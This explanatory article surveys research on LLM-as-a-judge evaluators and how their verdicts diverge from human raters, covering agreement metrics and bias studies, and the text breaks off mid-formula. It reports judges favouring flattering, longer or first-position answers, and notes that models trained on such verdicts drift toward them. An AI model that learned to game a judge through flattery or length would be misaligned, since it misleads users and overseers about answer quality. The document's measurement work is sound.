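# Where AI judges and human raters systematically disagree

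## What does it mean for an AI judge to disagree with people?

Large language models (LLMs), which power ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that continue whatever text they receive. Since about 2023, developers have also used them to grade answers. One model answers a question, and a second model, the AI judge, either scores the answer or chooses between it and a rival one. Researchers mostly call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". AI judges now rank models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Companies also use them to catch a product's bad answers before release, and developers use their verdicts as rewards in training.

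In each of these jobs, the AI judge replaces a human rater, whose scores or choices would otherwise decide the matter. Researchers therefore test a judge on answers that people have already rated and count how often the verdicts match. Some mismatches are random, but others consistently favor one kind of answer. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do, a model trained on its verdicts will drift towards answers that are longer than people want.

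### From prompt to verdict

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judging procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to judge and C is the context around it, mostly instructions. The operator ⊕ joins the two into one prompt, P is the language model that continues the prompt, and E is the resulting verdict. Often the instructions in C are the only difference between a judge and an ordinary chatbot.

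*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes its full prompts, which are examples of C in practice. For pairwise comparisons, the researchers told the model to act as an impartial judge, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The user's question followed, then the two answers, labelled A and B. The model had to write a short explanation and end with a single letter for A, B or a tie. The order of the answers still affected the model's choices, so the researchers ran every comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

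Absolute scoring is simpler. The judge sees one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. It also takes fewer calls at scale. Scoring takes one call per answer, whereas comparing every pair of models takes 15 comparisons per question for 6 models and 1,225 for 50. But scores can miss small differences between two answers, and they tend to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

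Either format can include a reference answer. On ten maths questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model in 2023) accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each question separately and pasted its solution into the judging prompt, failures fell to 3 of 20.

Where no single right answer exists, a rubric can partly substitute for one. It lists criteria, each with a yes-or-no verdict or a scale of levels. A judge can read the whole rubric at once or take one criterion per request, and Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested both in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Splitting the rubric up is meant to prevent the halo effect, long familiar from human grading, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on the others.

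### Why judges replaced much human rating

Human grading is slow and costs money. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters $20 for every 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE were the older, cheaper alternative, but they count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so a good answer in different words scores low. An AI judge can score an answer on its meaning, and it can grade ten thousand answers overnight.

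The best-known evidence that the swap was safe came from MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-turn questions in the 2023 paper. Six models answered them, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. On the opening questions GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human rater 85% of the time. Two human raters picked the same winner as each other 81% of the time. (GPT-4 also mostly passed a test with padded answers that two weaker judges mostly failed.)

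The 85% figure excludes ties and every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Together, these exclusions removed 36% of the votes. With those votes included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

As Zheng and colleagues point out, the way agreement is calculated also favours the judge in comparisons with people. Suppose three raters vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so human agreement is a third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters. Any judge that reliably sides with the majority will therefore score higher than human agreement, even if it understands the answers no better than the majority does.

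For models newer than GPT-4, the gap between AI judges and people depends heavily on how much people disagree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models' agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

### Which people?

"Agreement with humans" could mean agreement with several different groups. Crowd annotators are paid workers who follow written guidelines to grade answers to questions that other people wrote. Experts also grade answers to other people's questions, but they know enough to check whether an answer is right. Users ask the questions themselves, so only they know what they wanted.

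The main source of user verdicts is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The visitors get no rubric. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise voting because they saw no way to hold so many strangers to one grading standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the site is now called Arena and that every major AI laboratory uses it. A vote there records satisfaction with an answer, but visitors may not know whether the answer is true, since people who already know have less reason to ask.

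Crowd raters and experts sometimes prefer different answers. Chiang and colleagues found that experts who re-judged a sample of Arena battles agreed with the original voters 72% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts had rated every pair. He kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. These should be the easy pairs, but the crowd and the experts still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. The three AI judges that Jha tested on a wider sample all matched the crowd more often than they matched the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer could therefore raise a judge's measured agreement with humans by several points by hiring crowd workers instead of experts.

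The gap between experts and crowds varies. For German hate speech on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that an expert matched the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

Human standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tracked 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month as people grew harder to please. An AI judge with a fixed standard would have seemed more lenient than those voters with each passing month. Pairwise choices are a steadier basis for comparison, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024.

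### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, because two raters who never looked at the answers would still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa takes that part out:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

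Suppose two raters each pick answer A half the time and agree on 70% of pairs. By chance, both would pick A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and B on another 25%, so Pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

If each rater instead picks A 80% of the time and they agree on 80% of pairs, agreement is higher than before but kappa is slightly lower. Chance alone now gives an agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Lopsided verdicts like these occur whenever raters judge whether answers are acceptable and most of them are.

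Careful studies report both raw agreement and kappa, and do so between human annotators as well as between the AI judge and humans. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, the AI judge and the human annotators agreed on 86.7% of labels, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76. For scores on an ordered scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats being off by one level as a smaller error than being off by three.

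### How a high correlation can hide a harsh or lenient judge

Many studies of scoring judges instead report a correlation, usually Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together on a straight line. It ignores whether one set is consistently higher than the other. Suppose people give four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a judge gives the same answers 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is 1.0, even though the judge scored every answer two points higher than people did.

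In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) measured both correlation and kappa for 54 judges on the same 1,994 answers. Thirty-six judges met the correlation threshold of 0.80, but only 27 of those also reached the level of kappa found between human experts.

AI judges can differ widely in how harshly they grade, even when their scores correlate about equally well with human scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges graded 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. By comparison, on a set of English essays that were each graded by two trained people, the two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale.

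Current AI judges seem to be harsher than human raters more often than they are more lenient, at least on graded rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch found that three recent language-model judges gave lower scores than the human raters on six of seven panels. On essays by English learners, the raters put 36.3% of their marks in the top two levels, while none of the three judges put more than 4.2% there. But in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small older models gave higher scores than the human raters on average.

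How much an offset matters depends on how the scores are used. If a judge scores every essay 100 points below the human score, the ranking and all pairwise comparisons stay the same, but some essays may fall below a pass mark. With one of the harsher judges and a pass mark of 600, Sunkavalli found that 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by the judge's. Correcting for the judge's average offset cut that to 10%, but 16% of essays now passed by the judge's score and failed by the human one, because applying the same correction to every essay can't fix a judge that is harsher on some essays than on others.

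### Random and systematic disagreement

An offset distorts pairwise comparisons when it varies with the answer, and neither percent agreement nor kappa detects this. Suppose a judge and a human rater compare 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and disagree on 30.

| | Even split | Lopsided split |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 70 | 70 |
| Judge picks the longer answer, person the shorter | 15 | 25 |
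| Judge picks the shorter answer, person the longer | 15 | 5 |
| Longer answers the person picks | 50 | 50 |
| Longer answers the judge picks | 50 | 70 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The even split looks like random error. The judge may be careless, or the pairs close, but the errors are unrelated to length and cancel out over many pairs. The lopsided split is systematic disagreement. The judge picks the longer answer 70 times where the person picks it 50 times, and more pairs of the same kind would make this lean clearer. If each of the 30 disagreements were a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about once in 3,000 tries. Agreement and kappa are the same in both columns, so to find the lean, someone has to suspect that length matters and then count how often the judge, rather than the person, chose the longer answer when they disagreed.

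Real splits can be more extreme than this. Jha ran one judge twice on 500 comparisons, changing only the required format of its verdict. That moved 146 verdicts from A to B and 3 from B to A.

Repeating a judgment and averaging the results reduces only random error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same judge gave the same verdict on 86% of repeated trials, while different judges agreed with one another 76% of the time. More trials would even out the random variation in a single judge's verdicts but would not remove its preference for, say, whichever answer comes first.

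Even a highly accurate annotator can bias a study's conclusion. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates an experiment with an annotator that labels almost everything correctly but misses 25% of the true positives in the treatment group and 1% of those outside it. This makes the outcome look rarer under treatment than it is. Another simulated annotator, also highly accurate, has roughly the reverse pattern and biases the conclusion in the opposite direction.

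### Whose mistake is it?

When an AI judge systematically disagrees with people, the judge is not always at fault, but sometimes it clearly is. In one of the maths examples from 2023, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. GPT-4 marked an answer of $295 as correct and repeated the wrong sum in its own working, although it had answered $280 when asked the question alone.

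Human raters also make mistakes. When a rater's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some of those raters had presumably overlooked something, but others may have been persuaded by a fluent explanation, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

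AI judges and human raters may also be working to different instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect this is why the judges marked essays harshly, since the human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' rubric didn't spell out. The rubric's top grammar level mentions native-like language, and a judge that takes the phrase literally will rarely give a learner that level. They offer this as a guess, and one specialised grading model using the same rubric came within half a percentage point of the raters' accuracy on those essays.

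In the remaining cases, nobody has made a mistake. Chiang and colleagues found that the experts who re-judged Arena battles disagreed with each other mostly over prompts with no correct answer. One reader may want a short reply and another a thorough one. A judge that consistently favors the thorough reply has a preference, and checking the facts won't resolve its disagreement with the first reader.

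## How much of the disagreement is only people disagreeing with each other?

When two people choose different winners, an AI judge has to disagree with at least one of them. Some disagreement between AI judges and people is therefore unavoidable, however good the judge is. If nearly all of it came from people disagreeing with each other, developers would gain more from clearer rating instructions than from better judges.

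### The case for ambiguity

Three doctoral students at Harvard argue for roughly this view in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 14 published political science studies that each sorted texts by a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text concerns taxes. They drew 100 texts from each study and labelled them all themselves, following written instructions called a codebook. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts from the same codebooks. The students never discussed hard cases, because doing so would have given them information the models lacked.

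To find out where the models disagreed with people, the students set aside one person's labels at a time. They counted a text as clear if the other two people had given it the same label, and as ambiguous if they had not. They then compared each model's labels with the ones set aside. The fall in agreement from 0.89 to 0.66 described earlier is the average for the seven studies where people agreed most. In the other seven, agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

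The models also disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided people. The students measured the models' disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models answering yes. The score is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the high-agreement studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where people were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where people split.

Rewriting one codebook gave more direct evidence. People had agreed poorly on one of the 14 questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.27. (Alpha is related to kappa and has the same reference points, 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it can handle more than two raters and ordered scales.) The students added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and everyone labelled the texts again. Alpha between people rose to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with people.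 Much of the apparent error by both models and people came from vague instructions. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the new codebook was longer and more complicated.

The comparison somewhat favors the models because the students had no training or practice round. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Sorting political texts is also quite different from grading a chatbot's answers.

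A score of 0.25 is roughly equivalent to a vote of 11 to 2, so most of the models tended to choose the same reading even on texts that people read both ways. Some of that contrast comes from selection, since the students picked these texts because people split on them. Ambiguity can explain which texts models and people disagree on, even if the models' choices on those texts are not random.

### Low kappas on MT-Bench

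Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, eleven of them released between August 2025 and March 2026. On MT-Bench, the judges picked the human-preferred answer 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.48 to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. With three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) and chance agreement of a third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out every pair that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them.

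With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time in 2023 results, a kappa of about 0.49. People agreed with each other 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.45. By this rough estimate, the 21 judges agree with people on MT-Bench about as well as people agree with each other.

Strong judges also do much better when there is a right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons labelled for correctness, and 0.49 on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.84 and 0.51. For these two models, most of the shortfall on MT-Bench looks like a matter of taste. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, which had a kappa of only 0.33 on JudgeBench.

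### How a pooled label flatters the judge

The strongest evidence against the ambiguity view comes from software engineering. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed three sets of human ratings:

- Three raters scored each of 1,163 summaries of computer code for content, conciseness and fluency.
- Six raters scored 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change, on how well each message said what had changed and why.
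- Nine students scored the readability of 124 pieces of code.

Researchers usually combine the ratings of each item into one label, often the median, which cancels out much of the individual raters' noise. They then report how well the judge matches this label alongside how well individual raters match each other. The judge has the easier test because it is compared with a less noisy label.

He and colleagues gave people the same test. They left out one rater, took the median of the others, and checked how closely the left-out rater matched it. They did this for every rater in turn and calculated a single alpha from all the resulting pairs. This matched human baseline can be compared directly with the judge's score:

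matched gap = α(each rater, median of the other raters) − α(judge, median of all raters)

A positive gap means people are ahead. The table gives the scores of the best judge from each original study, all of them models from 2023 or 2024.

| | Judge and pooled label | Person and person | Person and the other raters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages: why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages: what | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
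| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Summary content, Java | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The judge comes out ahead of people on readability and on the "why" of commit messages in the usual comparison. But people led on all three benchmarks and on every criterion when the matched baseline was used, although the readability gap could be due to chance.

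The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all scored significantly below the matched baseline on every criterion, though they used prompts that earlier researchers had written for older models. The exceptions were two systems that combine several verdicts from a smaller model. They scored 0.52 and 0.46 on readability, not significantly different from the human score of 0.40.

Even with the matched baseline, looking only at contested items can mislead. On the Java summaries where all three raters gave different content scores, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.45, while the human figure was 0.02. This gap doesn't show that the model judges hard cases better than people do. These summaries were grouped together because the raters disagreed on them, so any judge whose scores weren't used in the grouping will look better than those raters.

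He and colleagues showed this by scoring one human rater as if that person were the judge, using only summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The human rater beat the baseline by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

### Disagreement where people agree

Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because AI judges often differ from human raters even where the raters agree with each other. On the summaries that all three raters gave the same content score, the three newer models had alphas of only 0.52 to 0.68 with that score.

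Raters sometimes all agree by chance, so perfect human agreement on these items is too strict a standard. For the commit messages, He and colleagues used five of the six raters to identify the clear items, then scored the sixth. Human agreement on the clear items dropped from 1.00 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", and GPT-4 was still significantly below it. After a similar check on readability, the judge's shortfall could no longer be distinguished from chance.

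A judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, yet often differ from them on the items they agree about. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what chatbots do when a user disputes their answer. One label has four values for what happens to the chatbot's original claim. On this label, the judge's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, and two experts had a kappa of 0.54 with each other. But when both experts chose the same value, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four values into two, for keeping or dropping the claim, raised this to 85.2%, so the judge mostly had trouble with the finer distinctions.

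The sharpest contrast between how well people agree with each other and how well AI judges agree with people is in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two people was 0.967. Two small judge models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had correlations of 0.275 and 0.340 with the people's average score. The people hardly disagreed, so their disagreement can't explain a gap that size. On maths, LLaMA's correlation was 0.026, which means its scores were nearly unrelated to people's.

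This is an extreme case, though. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, and the judges have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models at the top of current benchmarks. The result shows that a judge can fail even when the case isn't ambiguous, but it is little evidence of how often strong judges do.

### Random error and repeat consistency

Some disagreement comes from the judge giving different verdicts on the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each, and the same judge repeated its verdict 86% of the time. Even if a judge's usual verdict always matched the human one, a single verdict from it would match only 86% of the time.

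Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's output) to 0 cut the rate of inconsistent verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. These figures include the effect of answer order, which varied at random between trials.

Most of the instability came from 15 of the 29 pairs, which were mostly writing, coding and reasoning tasks. Their average rate was 23.6%, compared with 2.9% for the other 14. A majority vote over 11 trials matched the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time on average, but the unstable pairs needed 15 trials to reach even 90%.

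High consistency isn't evidence of good judgment either. The two small judges that correlated so weakly with people gave the same score on all three attempts for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of the judges they tested, 0.992 where 1 is perfect. But when they showed it every pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, rather than the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and favoured one position about 62% of the time.

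Ambiguity in the answers can't produce this lean toward one position, because each answer appeared equally often in both. But Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no lean, coming within half a percentage point of an even split.

### Comparing whole distributions of verdicts

Suppose each of 100 prompts has a long and a short answer, and people are evenly divided on every prompt. Two people will agree on about 50 prompts, and a judge that always picks the long answer will also agree with any one person on about 50. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish this judge from a person, even though it picks the long answer 100 times and a person picks it about 50 times. If 60% of people preferred the long answer on every prompt, the judge would look better than a person, because it would agree with people 60% of the time, while two people would agree with each other 52% of the time.

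To detect such a lean on divisive items, researchers have to keep all the human verdicts and compare their spread with the judge's.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, did this with 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with emotions from a list of 28. Four language models labelled each comment 40 times, at several temperatures, which gave a spread of labels for each model. The researchers compared the two spreads using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

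JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Here p is the human distribution, q is the model's, and m is the average of the two. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. If three of five people choose amusement and two choose annoyance, a model that answers amusement all 40 times matches the majority label but has a JSD of 0.24.

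The four models' average JSD ranged from 0.45 to 0.59, and it grew as people disagreed more. A much smaller model trained on the same collection of human labels averaged 0.30. Inoshita and colleagues also tested whether the models were unsure about the same comments as people. They measured this by the entropy of the labels, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same label and rises as the choices scatter. The correlation between human and model entropy was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the smaller model.

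These models evidently don't reproduce human uncertainty well, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Repeated samples from one model differ from the opinions of several people, and the study gives no figure for how far apart two groups of people would be, which could be large. If two panels of three people are drawn at random from a population evenly split between two labels, nearly one time in five one panel will split 2 to 1 and the other will vote unanimously for the first panel's minority label. The JSD between them is then 0.46, about the same as the best model's average.

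In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) studied why people disagree about which of two answers is better. Annotators had seriously disagreed on 39% of the answer pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers read samples of those pairs and recorded the causes of disagreement, allowing several per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
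|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors account for only a modest part of this disagreement. Most of the causes are things careful people can differ on, and length is the most common cause in both collections.

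The AI judge in the study picked a winner nearly as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref it did so for 73.8% of the pairs they disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. The judge also seemed to have a fixed preference for how to handle unclear requests. It gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several possible meanings and 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify. Zhang and colleagues did not compare those scores with people's, so people may share the preference. Either way, a model trained on such scores would learn not to ask users for clarification.

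### What a fair human baseline requires

For a fair baseline, several people should rate each item with the same instructions and information as the judge. Researchers need to keep the individual ratings, because a pooled label can't show whether the judge departed from a consensus or sided with a minority. When they hold out one person's ratings for comparison, they should score that person and the judge against the same kind of target. If they report contested items separately, they should use different raters to identify those items and to score them.

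The human baseline also depends on who the raters are. In the political science study, 165 crowd workers agreed with the doctoral students less than the recent models did. A judge could beat a baseline made from such workers and still do worse than careful readers.

When a single number is necessary, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, or HCA. It places a judge on a scale where 0 is a scorer that draws scores at random, in the proportions people use them, and 1 is the agreement between individual people:

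HCA = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H)

For each item, R, J and H are the average distances from each person's rating to the random scores, the judge's score and the other people's ratings, respectively. The weight w is R − H, or 0 if people's ratings are further from each other than from the random scores. If all five scores on a 1-to-5 scale are equally common, an item rated 5, 5, 5 gets a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4, 3 gets 0.67, and one rated 1, 3, 5 gets 0. A judge that gives 4 to each of the first two items has an HCA of 0.60.

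Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 for "what" and 0.76 for "why" on commit messages. It scored −0.32, worse than random, on the conciseness of Java summaries. It scored 0.85 on readability, but people agreed so little about readability that the human and random reference points were close together, and most judges' scores were too uncertain to rank.

Two formal tests address whether a model may replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn and checks statistically whether the model has the advantage. If the model wins against at least half of the annotators, the test supports using it. The test requires the same annotators to have rated every item, which is rare in large datasets.

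*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, swaps one for the model's, and checks whether the mixed set agrees at least about as well as the all-human set. Because the test measures only agreement, a judge that always resolves divisive items in the same direction could still pass. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the models passed in about half of the set-ups. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough to run the test.

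## How do researchers find out what drives the disagreement?

Agreement scores measure how much an AI judge disagrees with human raters, but not the reasons for it. Researchers can read contested answers to look for possible causes, but this is slow, and they can report only the causes they notice. They can also edit answers and check whether the verdicts change, or collect thousands of verdicts on unedited answers and look for statistical patterns.

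### Editing one property at a time

Long answers often contain more information than short ones, so a judge that picks them may be rewarding the information rather than the length. Researchers separate these effects through controlled editing, in which they change one property of an answer, keep everything else the same and ask the judge again. If the verdict changes more often than it does when the judge re-evaluates the unedited answers, the edit is responsible.

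Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested judges for 12 suspected biases in this way, using a language model for much of the editing. In one test they added an invented book citation to the worse of two answers. In another they left the answers unchanged and told the judge that 90% of people preferred one of them. They counted a changed verdict as a sign of bias. They used no human raters and listed this as an advantage, saying it cut costs and removed human subjectivity.

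The edit must change only one property, so the instructions are strict. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used GPT-4o to make the wrong answer in each pair about 50% longer by restating its points, with instructions to add no new facts or arguments. The paper used a separate prompt to polish the wording of both answers.

A language model told to change only one feature of a text sometimes changes others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this matters by testing whether a reward model (a language model retrained to output a score instead of text) scored film reviews differently when they started with a vowel. The opening letter should have made no difference. But the researchers had put typos into the reviews that started with a vowel, and GPT-4o fixed the typos whenever it rewrote one to start with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6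 after the rewrite, so comparing the two versions would wrongly suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

The solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turns the consonant version back into one that starts with a vowel, and the researcher compares the two rewrites, both free of typos. In this example both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be.

Rewriting twice works if the editor makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score independently of the property being tested. Typo fixes meet these conditions well. Changes made while adjusting length may not, since a model may add a new example when it lengthens an answer and drop a fact when it shortens one. On several leading reward models, comparing long answers with short ones gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than rewriting twice did.

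Even a clean edit doesn't show why the judge reacted. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) changed the years in answers' citations, either to random wrong years or to years in the future. A future year is plainly wrong, but the random years hurt answers more, by 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points depending on the judge. The judges clearly responded to the edits, but perhaps not because the citations had become invalid.

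### BiasScope and the automated search

Controlled editing can only test properties that somebody already suspects. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated the search for suspects. Their program starts with seven known biases and repeats four steps:

1. A large "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of the known biases.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its verdicts. When it picks the worse answer, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to produce more mistakes.
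3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases it sees in them and merges duplicates.
4. For each new candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answer in each JudgeBench pair. If the judge now makes more errors than it did on the originals, the candidate joins the list of known biases.

Lai and colleagues ran up to four rounds on seven small open models. The number of biases they found ranged from 14 in Qwen3-8B to 48 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model. One was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. On average, the edits raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points.

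The rise in errors is better evidence than the number of biases BiasScope finds. A candidate bias passes if the error rate goes up at all, so an edit with no real effect would pass about half the time by chance. BiasScope also compares each original with only one rewrite, so it can't separate the effect of the intended bias from the effect of anything else the teacher changed.

Lai and colleagues checked whether length explained the effect of the edits, using RewardBench, another collection of answer pairs. The edits raised two judges' error rates by about 21 points on average. When the researchers cut the edited answers back to their original length, the rise was only about 2 points. They take the remaining 2 points as evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. The drop from 21 suggests that length explains much of the effect, although cutting off the end of an answer may also spoil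 it in other ways.

The researchers then used ten biases found in the smallest judge to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, with 1,178 pairs. GPT-4o picked the wrong answer in 74.7% of them, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, the best of the five judges, in 20.4%. These rates are high partly because the test includes only pairs that Qwen3-32B had misjudged in both answer orders.

### Would the same edits sway people?

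An AI judge that switches to a wrong answer because of the answer's style has made a mistake, but people might make the same mistake, in which case the judge and people still agree. JudgeBench-Pro doesn't show whether people would, because its human annotators checked the answers for correctness rather than choosing the one they preferred. Researchers have to show the same edits to both judges and people to find out where they disagree.

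In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human and model preferences for five properties: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made the pairs by rewriting answers twice, as in *RATE*. For each property, three people chose between the two versions of each of 100 answers, and the researchers used the majority choice. They then calculated skew, the share of pairs on which a rater picks the version with more of the property, and miscalibration, the share on which a model and the human majority choose differently.

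Without human ratings, a preference that people share can look like a severe bias in the model. Reward models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people also liked the lists, and the models differed from the human majority on only about 15% of pairs.

Three general-purpose judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about 50% of the time. The reward models picked it about as often as people did, but they still disagreed with the majority on about 41% of the pairs. Most of that disagreement had no consistent direction.

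Small gaps in the study are hard to interpret because the human figure, based on 100 pairs, has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. People could also declare a tie, which counts as not picking the edited version, while the models had to choose. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from pairs that people considered equal.

Answers that researchers edit for a study also differ from ordinary answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may notice a property more when it is the only difference between answers.

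### The Bridge model

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use unedited answers that people have already rated. Their statistical model, Bridge, assumes that every answer, or pair of answers, has a hidden human score, Zʰ. For pairwise comparisons, a higher Zʰ means that people like answer B more relative to answer A. An ordered logit, a standard model for outcomes with a natural order, turns this score into the probability of each verdict:

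P(A wins) = σ(α₁ − Zʰ)

P(tie) = σ(α₂ − Zʰ) − σ(α₁ − Zʰ)

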